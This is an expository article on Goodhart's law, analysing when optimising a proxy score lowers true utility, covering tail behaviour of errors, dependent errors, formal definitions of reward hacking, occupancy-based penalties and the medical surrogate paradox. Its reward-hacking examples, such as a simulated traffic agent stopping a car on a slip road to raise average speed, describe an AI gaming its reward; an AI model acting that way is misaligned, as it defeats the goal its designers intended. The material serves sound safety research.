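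The case of two power laws shows how much the linear factor matters. Let the density of U fall like x^(−γ) and that of e like x^(−β), both with finite variance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if γ is less than β, so that U has the heavier tail, the correlation among the selected options goes to 1. They also state that the correlation turns negative whenever γ is greater than β. But if γ exceeds β by less than 1, the constant in their formula has the opposite sign to the one they state, and their own expression for average U still grows. Nearly every selected option then has an ordinary U, and a few have a U large enough to keep raising the average. Average U falls back to E[U] only if γ exceeds β by more than 1, which agrees with Thomas and Kwa's condition.

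Their theorem also applies to a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang could only explore numerically, in which U is uniform and the error is log-normal. Their computations suggested that average U rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, but they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Log-normal error is subexponential and a uniform U has no tail, so average U must eventually return to 0.5, even if the second rise is real.

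### How strict selection should be

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for when to stop. Selection should not go below

α = √(1/ρ² − 1),

which is the same quantity as ε. For ρ = 0.9 this is about 48% (the paper prints 49%), so nobody should be choosier than taking roughly the better half. For ρ = 0.99 it is 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule behind these figures comes from the case of bounded U and power-law error, and even there it gives only an order of magnitude. In the example with ρ = 0.9 and β = 5, average U peaks at 0.87 near the top 13%. Stopping at the top 48% would give an average of only 0.75.

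With exponential error, the gains stop at an α of roughly this order, but selecting more strictly does no harm. With two normal distributions, El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider selection essentially fine as long as α is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), which is 12% for ρ = 0.9 and about 2 in 100 billion for ρ = 0.99. Below that threshold, the correlation weakens but average U continues to rise. If U follows a power law, the harm can start at a much smaller α than the rule suggests. In their numerical example, ε is 1/256 and the strong effect appears only when around one option in four million is selected.

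The rule also gives no usable answer when ρ is below 0.71, because the minimum α it sets is then more than 100%. The correlations between citations and expert grades in the British data were at most 0.57, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid using citations to select papers. But the proof above shows that, under independent error, selecting by citations can't be worse than choosing papers at random.

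### What the comparison with no selection is worth

One commenter objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that if the worst possible result is to end up where one started, an AI company might read the theorem as permission to proceed at full speed. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that learns one task completely loses its ability to do another. They also argued that the starting point may be bad. If developers select among the outputs of an untrustworthy model and end up with nothing better than its average output, their safety work has achieved nothing. An unselected plan from a very capable system might leave the world in an irreversible random state.

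The guarantee is therefore relative to E[U], which depends on where the options come from. The model also leaves out the resources spent on the search, which are wasted if the search finds only large errors. The guarantee requires U and e to be independent. If they aren't, average U can fall below E[U], although Majka and El-Mhamdi report that dependence doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect when both are light-tailed.

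Thomas and Kwa also note that real optimisation differs from selection above a threshold, because training has its own biases towards some solutions, which might favour either U or e. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the analysis to training that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, where the tail of the error also matters.

The practical advice is to make a proxy's errors light-tailed, because the tail of U is usually unknown. It is difficult to check whether they are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest studying the errors in a sample of options whose U is known, but they point out that such samples are often biased and may be too small to show the tail. A sample of 100 options has only about a 10% chance of containing an error of the size that occurs once in a thousand, and selecting the top one in a million depends on far larger errors.

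They also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has shown before. V underestimated this drift but had a correlation of 0.8 with U across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version with the highest V had a U of 986, while the best version had a U of 56,539. The errors looked heavy-tailed but weren't independent of U, so the example suggests only that feedback between an algorithm and its users can produce very large errors.

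*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes from this line of work that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, and so need a fixed limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The first claim is well supported for heavy-tailed errors, because the breaking point depends on the tails of both U and e, which can't be inferred from the correlation or the data on V. The paper also argues that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default and that true utility can fall without bound. The theorems for independent errors don't support either claim. Under them, average U can fall only as far as E[U], and it doesn't fall at all when the error has a normal or exponential distribution.

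## Errors that depend on true utility

The guarantee that selecting by V is never worse than not selecting depends on the error being independent of U. The proof groups options by their error and uses the fact that every group has the same average U before selection. If the options with the largest errors also have the lowest U, a high threshold selects mainly those options, and the average U of the selected options can fall below E[U].

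### Why independence is doubtful

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives two reasons to expect error to depend on true utility when people rate plans for AI safety research. More complicated or more heavily optimised plans probably have larger effects on the world and are also harder to judge, so both U and e vary more among them. But some very good plans may be easy to judge, because a computer can check even an ingenious formal proof. One reviewer of the post found independence implausible more generally, because people choose a proxy that works in ordinary conditions, and its errors may be quite different elsewhere.

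A fixed range for the score V is enough to make its error depend on U. If V runs from 0 to 10 and an option has a U of −50, its error is at least 50. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that when U has long tails and V does not, the very large positive errors essentially come from very low values of U. They suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that the harm from over-optimising may then depend mostly on whether U has a thicker tail on its good side or its bad side. Large errors on terrible options don't always matter, though. Someone selecting for high V won't pick an option with U = −50 and V = 0, even though its error is 50.

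Some indirect evidence also comes from reward models, which are programs that score a language model's outputs. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found that their scores looked light-tailed. If errors are light-tailed and independent of U, more optimisation should keep raising U, but in earlier experiments, optimising small reward models too far lowered it. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence explains the discrepancy, perhaps because outputs with a very high error tend to have features that people dislike. The other explanations they mention are that a better search would find heavy tails in the models they examined, or that the models in the earlier experiments had heavier-tailed errors.

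### Four outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and sort the results of raising the threshold into four types. Three are described in the first section: average U goes to its maximum in the benign effect, stays below its maximum in the weak effect, and goes to its minimum in the strong effect. The fourth is *no* Goodhart effect, in which average U also goes to its maximum but the correlation between U and V among the selected options stays positive instead of going to zero.

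In 2024, El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead defined the effect by the correlation among the top fraction α. They called it weak if this correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative, and added an *infinite* effect, in which average U falls without limit. Several cases therefore have different names under their definitions.

| Case | By the 2024 definitions | By the 2025 definitions |
|---|---|---|
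| Independent, U and e normal | Weak | Benign |
| Independent, U uniform, e exponential | Weak | Weak |
| Independent, U uniform, e a power law | Strong | Weak |
| Average U falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

Readers comparing the two papers could most easily misread the third row. In that row, average U falls back only to E[U], which is far above the minimum. The 2025 paper's strong effect requires U and e to be dependent, or U to be constant.

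The newer definitions also have problems. In the first row, the correlation is positive at every threshold but shrinks to zero, so the case meets the conditions, as written, for both "none" and "benign". "Weak" covers a very wide range, from selection that no longer helps to selection that is worse than choosing at random.

### Jointly normal utility and error

Suppose that U and e are jointly normal with mean zero. Let a be the variance of U, b the variance of e and c their covariance. (In the previous section, b was the slope.) The covariance of U and V is a + c, the variance of V is a + b + 2c, and by the same argument as before,

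E[U | V = v] = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × v.

The table takes a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Covariance c | Slope | Correlation of U and V | Average U of the top 1% by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 2.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.61 |
| −0.4 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 2.38 |

The case with the lowest slope gives the best selection. When c is positive, the evaluator tends to overrate good options and underrate bad ones. This spreads out V, so each unit of V corresponds to less U, but it also makes the ranking more accurate. When c is negative, the evaluator tends to underrate good options, and an option with V = 3 has an expected U of 4. Smith and Winkler's correction would then have to raise a high estimate instead of shrinking it. The slope is needed to predict U from V, while the correlation determines how much selecting a given fraction of options raises the average U.

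The correlation between U and V is

(a + c) / √(a(a + b + 2c)),

which has the same numerator as the slope and so always has the same sign. A positively correlated proxy therefore can't do harm in the normal case, however strong the selection. Harm requires c to be below −a, and since a covariance can't exceed √(ab) in size, this is possible only if the error varies more than U does. The example in the section on scales, in which expected U fell by 0.4 for each unit of V, had a correlation of −0.45. Anyone who checked U for a reasonable sample of options would have noticed.

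### When ambitious options vary more in both respects

Zero covariance doesn't imply independence, and the dependence that remains can be helpful. Suppose that every plan has a level of ambition R, and that

U = R × Z₁ and e = R × Z₂,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent normal quantities with mean zero, unrelated to R. Ambitious plans then have larger effects and are harder to judge, as in the first of the two reasons above. Among plans with the same R, expected U is a fixed share of V, and R cancels out of that share. The same straight line therefore holds for all plans together.

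The line holds even if R is sometimes so large that both U and e have heavy tails. If Z₁ has half the spread of Z₂, expected U is one fifth of V at every threshold. U also had half the scale of e in an independent heavy-tailed case in the previous section, but there average U returned to E[U] under strict selection. Heavy tails caused that failure because an enormous error usually came with an ordinary U. Here an enormous error usually comes from a very ambitious plan, whose U is also likely to be far from zero, and selecting for high V still favours the good plans among these.

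This model belongs to the *elliptical* distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* had suggested them as a more natural assumption than independence. The reply was that they could arise if every property of a plan affected both its quality and the rating error to some degree. But a property that makes people approve irrationally, such as a trick that gets a rater to type a very large number, seems likely to affect only the rating error. The favorable result also requires that ambitious plans be no worse on average than modest ones.

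### When the best options are the easiest to judge

An evaluator who makes no mistakes about the best plans can be less safe than one who does, so the second reason for dependence is less reassuring than it sounds. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which U is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for options with U between −1 and 1, and zero for all other options.

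The evaluator is *unbiased*, meaning that the error averages zero at every value of U. In this example, the average U of the options that pass does not grow without limit as the threshold t rises, although it would if the larger error applied at every U. An exceptional option can pass a high threshold only if its U is at least t, while an option in the noisy band can pass with a large error. Because the error has twice the spread of U, nearly all the options that pass soon come from the band as t rises.

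Kwa and colleagues state that average U then goes to 0, but it goes to 1. When errors are normal, strict selection strongly favours better options within the band, as it does when errors are independent, so the options that pass concentrate near the band's upper edge. Their point still holds, because dependence limits a gain that would otherwise be unbounded.

One author had earlier hoped for a theorem that light-tailed errors at every value of U would be enough to prevent failure, but the example ruled this out. According to the discussion under the original post, the success of proxies with independent light-tailed errors depends on good options being overrated as much as mediocre ones.

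The result is much worse if the noisy band is moved so that the evaluator makes errors only about options with U between −3 and −2, again with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Only about 2% of options are in this band, and the correlation between U and V is 0.96. But once the threshold t is high enough, nearly everything that passes comes from the band, and average U approaches −2, well below the 0 that random choice would give. Average U is still positive at t = 4, but options from the band dominate by t = 6, which fewer than one option in a million passes.

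Dependence can change the kind of Goodhart effect even when U and e both have light tails, contrary to what Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude. In the jointly normal case, the effect is benign when the errors are independent and stays benign only while c is above −a. If c is below −a, the slope is negative and average U falls without limit as the threshold rises, so the effect is strong. In the two noisy-band examples, dependence turns a benign effect into a weak one, even though V is positively correlated with U in both. Someone who knew which options were easy to judge could do better in these examples than by ranking on V alone. They could take the score of a checked proof at face value and shrink the other scores, as Smith and Winkler recommend for estimates of unequal reliability.

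### An unbiased evaluator who selects the worst options

Average U can also fall without limit under an unbiased evaluator. Thomas and Kwa give an example as the solution to an exercise. In it, U has the density ½ exp(−|u|), so good and bad options are equally common and extreme ones are rare. The evaluator judges every option with a U of 0 or more perfectly. For an option with negative utility u, it makes an error of either u² − u or −(u² − u), with equal probability.

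For example, an option with U = −3 gets an error of 12 or −12, so it scores 9 or −15, which average to −3. An option with U = 9 also scores 9, but such options are about 400 times rarer than those with U = −3.

An option passes a positive threshold t in one of two ways. Either its U is at least t, which has probability ½ exp(−t), or its U is at most −√t and the coin falls the right way, which has probability ¼ exp(−√t). The second probability shrinks much more slowly as t grows. Options that pass in the first way have a mean U of t + 1, and those that pass in the second have a mean U of −(√t + 1). Weighting these means by the two probabilities gives the mean U of all options that pass.

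| Threshold for V | Share of options that pass | Average U of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 28% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4.3% | −1.30 |
| 9 | 1.3% | −3.93 |
| 25 | 0.17% | −6.00 |

Mild selection helps, but an organisation that keeps only the top 4% would do better to choose at random. The correlation between U and V is 0.31, about as good as that of citation counts in many fields. An unbiased evaluator always has a positive correlation with U, because errors that average zero at every U have no covariance with it. In the normal case, a positive correlation would rule out harm.

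The evaluator's errors about a very bad option are enormous, and this might seem to be doing all the work. Thomas and Kwa therefore suggested a harder exercise, in which the variance of the error is at most 1 at every value of U. A construction by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that even this restriction doesn't prevent unlimited harm. They let −U be exponential, so that U is never positive and averages −1. At each value u, most of the error distribution is a power law with density proportional to x^(−β), where

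β = 4 + 1/(1 − u).

The construction adds a point mass at one negative error to bring the mean error to zero, and rescales the errors so that their variance is the same at every true utility u. Measuring only the mean and variance of the error would therefore show no difference between good and bad options.

Very large errors are more common among worse options. The chance of an error above x falls like x^(−4) at u = 0, where β is 5, but like x^(−3.1) at u = −9, where β is 4.1. However rare options near −9 are overall, they outnumber options near 0 above a high enough threshold, and the same is true of options near −90. The average U of the options above the threshold therefore goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

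However, average U falls very slowly. A rough calculation puts it between −3 and −4 when the threshold is a million times the typical error, and fewer than one option in 10²⁰ would pass such a threshold. Nobody selects that strictly among independent options. The construction shows what is possible, but Thomas and Kwa's example is more worrying because the harm starts within the top 10%.

Neither construction is evidence about actual evaluators. Thomas and Kwa said they left unlimited harm out of their main analysis because they couldn't think of a simple assumption about dependence that would produce it. A commenter warned them that, for any condition they used to replace independence, they would have to answer "in what realistic situations does such a setup arise, and why?" For their coin-tossing evaluator, a possible answer is an expert who understands sound plans completely but can't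 tell a dangerous plan from a brilliant one. The expert would also have to underrate dangerous plans as often and as badly as they overrate them, or the errors wouldn't average zero.

### Whether a lighter tail makes utility fall faster

Majka and El-Mhamdi's own strong case has an exponential U, which can't fall below 0, and a power-law error that is large mainly when U is small. If β is again the power in the density of the error and η its scale, average U among options with V above m falls towards zero like

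(η/m)^(β−1).

A larger β means a lighter tail and a faster fall. At a threshold of 10η, the formula gives about 1/1,000 if β = 4 and about 1/100,000 if β = 6. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that over-optimisation does damage faster when the error has a lighter tail, which is surprising because heavy tails were the danger in many other results.

The conclusion depends on measuring optimisation pressure by the threshold. An exponentially distributed U is rarely very large, so almost every option that passes a high threshold passes because of its error. The share of options that pass is therefore also about (η/m)^(β−1). At 10η, the selector keeps one option in 1,000 in the first case and one in 100,000 in the second, so the comparison is between two very different degrees of selection. For both values of β, average U is roughly proportional to the share kept, so keeping the same small fraction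 gives roughly the same average U in both cases.

An extreme case shows why β drops out. Suppose the option with the smallest U has the largest error, the option with the second smallest U has the second largest error, and so on. When α is small enough, the top fraction α by V consists of the options with the largest errors, which are also those with the lowest U, so their average U is about α/2. The tail of the error affects these options' scores but not which options are selected.

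Before that limit, a lighter tail can be safer. The next table uses this extreme version with two errors that both have standard deviation 0.87. The correlation between U and V is 0.63 for β = 4 and 0.59 for β = 6.

| Options kept | Average U if β = 4 | Average U if β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 10% | 2.77 | 2.53 |
| Top 1% | 3.53 | 3.39 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.93 | 1.94 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.0003 | 0.10 |

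Both proxies work well down to the top 1%, because exceptional options still outnumber those with exceptional errors among the options selected. Under stricter selection both fail, and the one with the heavier tail fails sooner. By the top one in a million, the two averages are practically equal.

A threshold is the natural measure for a regulator who sets a fixed pass mark, and the original conclusion holds in that case once the mark is high enough. For a developer who generates a thousand outputs and uses the best one, the fraction kept is more natural because it corresponds to the size of the search. That developer has no reason to expect a faster fall just because the error has a lighter tail.

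## Proxies correlated with true utility only under ordinary behaviour

An agent that maximises −U minimises true utility, but this isn't an example of Goodhart's law, because nobody would have used −U to measure U. A definition of harm from optimising a proxy must therefore specify what counts as a proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that it also needs a threshold for failure. Without one, it is unclear whether a language model trained on a flawed score has failed if it gives mediocre answers instead of nonsense.

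AI researchers call such failures *reward hacking*. In their models, each action in each state has a true reward U and a proxy reward V. A policy's value is the reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less.

### Proxies that can never mislead

The strictest standard for a proxy comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call V *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

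E(V | π′) > E(V | π) but E(U | π′) < E(U | π).

V is *unhackable* if no such pair exists, so that no increase in the proxy can ever come with a decrease in true utility.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and U is the number of rooms it cleans. If V counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable. If V counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on V than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on U. Ignoring differences in the rooms' importance can also be safe or unsafe. Counting rooms is unhackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is hackable when the kitchen is worth 3, because it favours the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) over the kitchen alone.

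The safe cases disappear if the robot can act at random. Suppose V counts the attic and bedroom, and the robot tosses a coin to decide between cleaning only the attic and cleaning nothing. It averages 0.5 on both V and U. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on V and 1 on U, so switching from cleaning the kitchen to tossing the coin raises V and lowers U.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy can be described by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Its value is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward, so both E(U | π) and E(V | π) are linear in the frequencies. If we plot policies by these frequencies, those with equal U lie on parallel flat surfaces, as do those with equal V. If the two sets of surfaces are tilted relative to each other, some small step raises V and lowers U. The only exceptions are a V or U that gives every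 policy the same value, and a V that ranks every policy exactly as U does. In the latter case, the policy values under V are a positive affine transformation of those under U, so V is true utility on another scale.

The theorem applies to any set of policies that includes all small variations on at least one of its policies. It therefore still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal by V, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

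Finite sets of policies, by contrast, can have an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to U. One can construct it by gradually changing U and stopping as soon as two policies that U ranked differently are tied. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit frequencies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this to require that the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for example, any proxy that isn't constant either agrees with U about which is better or reverses their order.

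Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A policy with low proxy value V and high true utility U counts against the proxy even if training would never find that policy. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A hackable proxy may therefore never be hacked in practice. The definition also can't separate good proxies from bad ones, because both citation counts and −U are hackable over the set of all policies.

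### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that designers choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour and picking a quantity that correlates with success under it. In a traffic simulation, for example, the true utility U is the negative of commute time and the proxy V is average speed. Among typical human drivers, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes.

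V is an *r-correlated proxy* for true utility U if the two have correlation r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy π₀ visits. Optimising V is reward hacking if the resulting policy has lower average U than π₀, and V is hackable if some policy that is optimal for V has lower average U than π₀.

This excludes −U, whose correlation with U is −1. It also makes π₀ the threshold, since an optimised policy that does worse than π₀ is worse than not optimising at all. The previous sections used the same comparison to test whether selection could be worse than choosing at random. The standard is modest, because a policy passes even if it barely improves on a poor base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

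The traffic simulation shows how such a correlation can miss a harmful strategy. A few automated cars share the road with human drivers, and an agent controls the automated cars to maximise average speed. The agent stops one of them on the slip road onto the motorway. The motorway traffic then flows freely, while the cars behind the stopped one wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block a slip road like this, so the strategy has almost no effect on r.

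*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes the same process in language models. Early in training, a high score correlates with real quality, but strong optimisation leads the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, for which the score is unreliable.

One could instead assume that the proxy V and the true utility U never differ by more than some constant c. A policy that maximises average V would then be at most 2c below the best possible average U. Laidlaw and colleagues reject this assumption because in many realistic cases V and U differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

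### A guarantee for policies that stay close

If V is reliable only under ordinary behaviour, an optimised policy should be safer when it stays close to that behaviour. The main theorem in *Correlated Proxies* makes this precise using the *occupancy measure* of a policy, which is the share of time it spends on each pair x of a state and an action, with later steps counting for less. Write q(x) for the occupancy measure of the new policy and q₀(x) for that of the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence* between them is

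D = Σ (q(x) − q₀(x))² / q₀(x).

D is zero if the two policies behave identically. Because the formula divides by q₀(x), D grows quickly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does. If the base policy does something 1% of the time and the new policy does it 11% of the time, with everything else reduced in proportion, D is about 1. If the new policy does it 32% of the time, D is about 10. The formula also applies to selection, where keeping a fraction α of the options gives D = 1/α − 1.

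Let g_V be the proxy gain, meaning the amount by which the new policy's average V exceeds the base policy's, in standard deviations of V under the base policy. Let g_U be the corresponding gain in U. The theorem states that

g_U ≥ (1/r) × (g_V − √((1 − r²) D)).

The right-hand side is the proxy gain minus a penalty for leaving ordinary behaviour, and the penalty is smaller when the correlation is higher. Because the gains are measured in standard deviations, U and V can have different units.

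Suppose r = 0.9 and the new policy raises V by one standard deviation. At D = 1, the penalty is √0.19, or about 0.44, so U must rise by at least (1 − 0.44)/0.9, or about 0.63 standard deviations. At D = 10, the penalty is 1.38 and the lower bound is −0.42, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fall in U. The theorem guarantees an improvement only when D is below about 5.3.

The proof is short. Rescale U and V so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let R = V − rU. The variance of R under the base policy is 1 + r² − 2r × r, which is 1 − r². Moving from the base policy to the new one changes the average of R by

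Σ (q(x) − q₀(x)) R(x) = Σ [√q₀(x) R(x)] × [(q(x) − q₀(x)) / √q₀(x)].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a sum of products like this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Here those sums are 1 − r² and D, so the average of R rises by at most √((1 − r²) D). The change in the average of R equals g_V − r g_U, and rearranging gives the theorem.

The same inequality shows that g_V can't exceed √D. The guaranteed gain in U is therefore never more than (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √D, which is 0.63√D for r = 0.9 and 0.27√D for r = 0.5. (The paper's text says that the bound decreases as r increases, but this limit rises with r.)

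Unlike the results in the previous two sections, the theorem assumes nothing about tails or independence beyond finite variances. It must hold for the worst U with the given correlation, so it is often very cautious. If V is normal and r = 0.9, the guarantee disappears when selection keeps less than about the top 4%. Yet if U and V are jointly normal, the top 1% by V has an average U 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. In the invented citation field, where r = 0.5, no citation threshold comes with a guarantee, although stricter thresholds keep raising average quality.

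The theorem also requires that the new policy never does anything the base policy never does, because r places no limit on U there.

Even within these limits, the bound may not guarantee any improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy raises both V and U but the bound is never above zero. For every such r, they also construct a case in which the policy with the best bound has the highest U, so the correlation alone doesn't determine which kind of case an agent faces.

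### Where the correlation comes from

The decision-maker can't compute r from V alone, because r is the correlation between V and U. Someone must either check U for a sample of ordinary behaviour or assume a value for r.

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the error of a learned proxy can give a lower bound on r, its correlation with true utility. Suppose V is fitted to U on behaviour from the base policy, and its average squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of U. Then r is at least 1 − ε, so an error of 10% of the variance gives a correlation of at least 0.9. Calculating this error requires measurements of U. If people supply ratings instead, a good fit shows only that V tracks the ratings, which is the problem Worley raised about his sense of beauty.

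One can also estimate r directly from a sample of true rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* suggests computing a confidence interval and using its lower end. If 100 checked cases have a correlation of 0.9, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. That interval assumes roughly normal data, and the sample can miss rare states. A state that the base policy visits once in 10,000 steps will probably not appear among the 100 cases, even if the optimised policy would spend most of its time there.

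### Five simulated environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition and their penalty in five environments where they could compute a stand-in for U:

- *Traffic*: the simulation described above, with a base policy that imitates a standard model of human driving.
- *Pandemic*: an agent sets lockdown rules, and V leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- *Glucose*: an agent gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. U measures the risk to their health, while V gives priority to the cost of the insulin.
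- *Chatbot*: a small reward model scores a language model's answers, and a much larger reward model stands in for U.
- *Tomatoes*: a robot waters plants in a small grid, but on one square it perceives every plant as watered.

V was positively correlated with U under the base policy in all five. The next table gives each policy's median true reward over five runs. "No penalty" means the agent maximised V alone. In the other two V columns, the agent maximised V minus a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, either between the policies' action probabilities in each state or between their occupancy measures.

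| Environment | Base policy | V, no penalty | V, action penalty | V, occupancy penalty | Trained on U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action penalty | Not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

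Maximising V without a penalty led to reward hacking every time. The true loss was about 25 times that of the base policy in the traffic environment and 8 times in the glucose environment. With the occupancy penalty, the agent beat the base policy in all five environments. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on U itself in the traffic and glucose environments, but only about 11% in the pandemic environment.

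The glucose results show why the penalty should apply to occupancy. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad class of penalties on action probabilities can't rule out hacking in general. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two penalties are equivalent, which may be one reason the usual action-based KL penalty works reasonably well there.

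These figures use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward. Someone who can't observe U can't do this, and the strength affects the results. In the glucose environment, the occupancy penalty gave −164.0 at the weakest setting and −113.3 at the strongest, both worse than the base policy. According to the theorem, the strongest setting should have been enough for any positive r, so the training probably either failed to optimise the penalised objective or misestimated the divergence, which a second neural network has to approximate.

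### Optimising for the worst compatible utility

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* treats the problem as a game. The agent chooses a policy, an imaginary opponent then chooses the worst U whose correlation with V is r under the base policy, and the agent looks for the policy that does best against this opponent. For a given policy, the worst possible gain in U is

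r g_V − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g_V²).

The formula has a geometric interpretation. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so r = 0.9 means that U and V point in directions about 26° apart. The change in behaviour also has a direction, and the cosine of its angle with V is g_V/√D. In the worst case, U lies on the opposite side of V from the change in behaviour, so the angle between U and the change is the sum of these two angles. The policy is certain to improve U only if that sum is below 90°.

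The next table compares the two bounds for r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation.

| Divergence D | Angle between V and the change in behaviour | Bound from Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 45° | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 63° | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 72° | −0.42 | −0.41 |

The newer, worst-case bound is never lower than the older one, and it can't be improved without knowing more about U than r. But for any policy that raises V, the two bounds change sign at the same divergence. The newer bound therefore guarantees larger gains, but only for policies that the older bound already guaranteed to be improvements.

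In experiments on the same five environments, the new method had much better worst-case results than the older one and similar results on the actual U. In the glucose environment with r = 0.9, its worst case was 1.7 standard deviations below the base policy, compared with 255 for the older method. In the traffic environment with r = 0.3, the corresponding figures were 268 and about 51,000.

Across four environments and every r tested, all the worst-case scores the paper reports for the new method are below zero, the score of the base policy. Many of the trained policies did improve the actual U, but the theorem didn't guarantee this.

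The results also depend heavily on r, which the user must choose. In the tomato environment, where the base policy had a true reward of 5.96, the method reached 8.24 with an assumed r of 0.4, but only 0.13 with r = 0.1 and 0.16 with r = 0.7. The paper recommends a moderate value when r is unknown, and suggests that future work could seek a policy that does reasonably well across all values of r.

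The method can be less cautious if U is known to be a weighted sum of listed features, because the opponent can then change only the weights. In the pandemic environment, this version raised true reward from −12.01 under the base policy to −9.90, compared with −11.01 for the general version. Its worst-case advantage shrinks when U depends on features that aren't on the list. If the list is complete, this version also restricts U in states that the base policy never visits, because the same weights apply there, while the general version doesn't restrict U in those states.

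### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers face a similar problem. Finding out whether a treatment helps patients live longer can take years, so they often measure a *surrogate*, such as blood pressure or tumour size. The *surrogate paradox* occurs when a treatment harms health even though it improves a surrogate that is positively associated with health.

For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, two drugs that suppressed these heartbeats increased deaths.

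In an invented example, half of the patients are fit and half are frail. V is whether a patient has a good marker reading, and U is whether the patient survives. The reading has no effect on survival but is more often good in fit patients. The drug improves the reading but lowers everyone's chance of survival by five percentage points.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Good reading, fit patients | 80% | 95% |
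| Good reading, frail patients | 20% | 85% |
| Survival, fit patients | 90% | 85% |
| Survival, frail patients | 60% | 55% |
| Good reading, all patients | 50% | 90% |
| Survival among those with a good reading | 84% | 71% |
| Survival among those with a bad reading | 66% | 62.5% |
| Survival, all patients | 75% | 70% |

Survival falls to 70%, although someone applying the figures for untreated patients would expect it to rise to about 82%. The reading remains positively associated with survival among treated patients, so checking that the proxy is still correlated with U would not reveal the harm.

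Four conditions together rule out the paradox:

- The treatment affects health only through the marker.
- Nothing else influences both the marker and health.
- A higher marker value never lowers expected health.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the marker upward, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance.

Under the first two conditions, expected health is the same function of the marker with and without treatment. The third condition is that this function never decreases as the marker rises, so by the dominance argument, treatment can't lower average health.

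The invented drug violates the first two conditions. Fitness influences both the reading and survival, so improving the reading brings no benefit. The side effect also acts on survival directly, not through the reading. If the reading had caused the whole 18-point difference in survival among untreated patients, the drug would have raised survival to about 77% despite its side effect.

A treatment can also do harm when only the last condition fails. Suppose health equals the marker value up to 6 and stays at 6 for any higher value. Without treatment, half the patients have a marker value of 4 and half have 6, so average health is 5. A treatment that leaves half of them at 1 and half at 12 raises the average marker value from 5 to 6.5 but lowers average health to 3.5.

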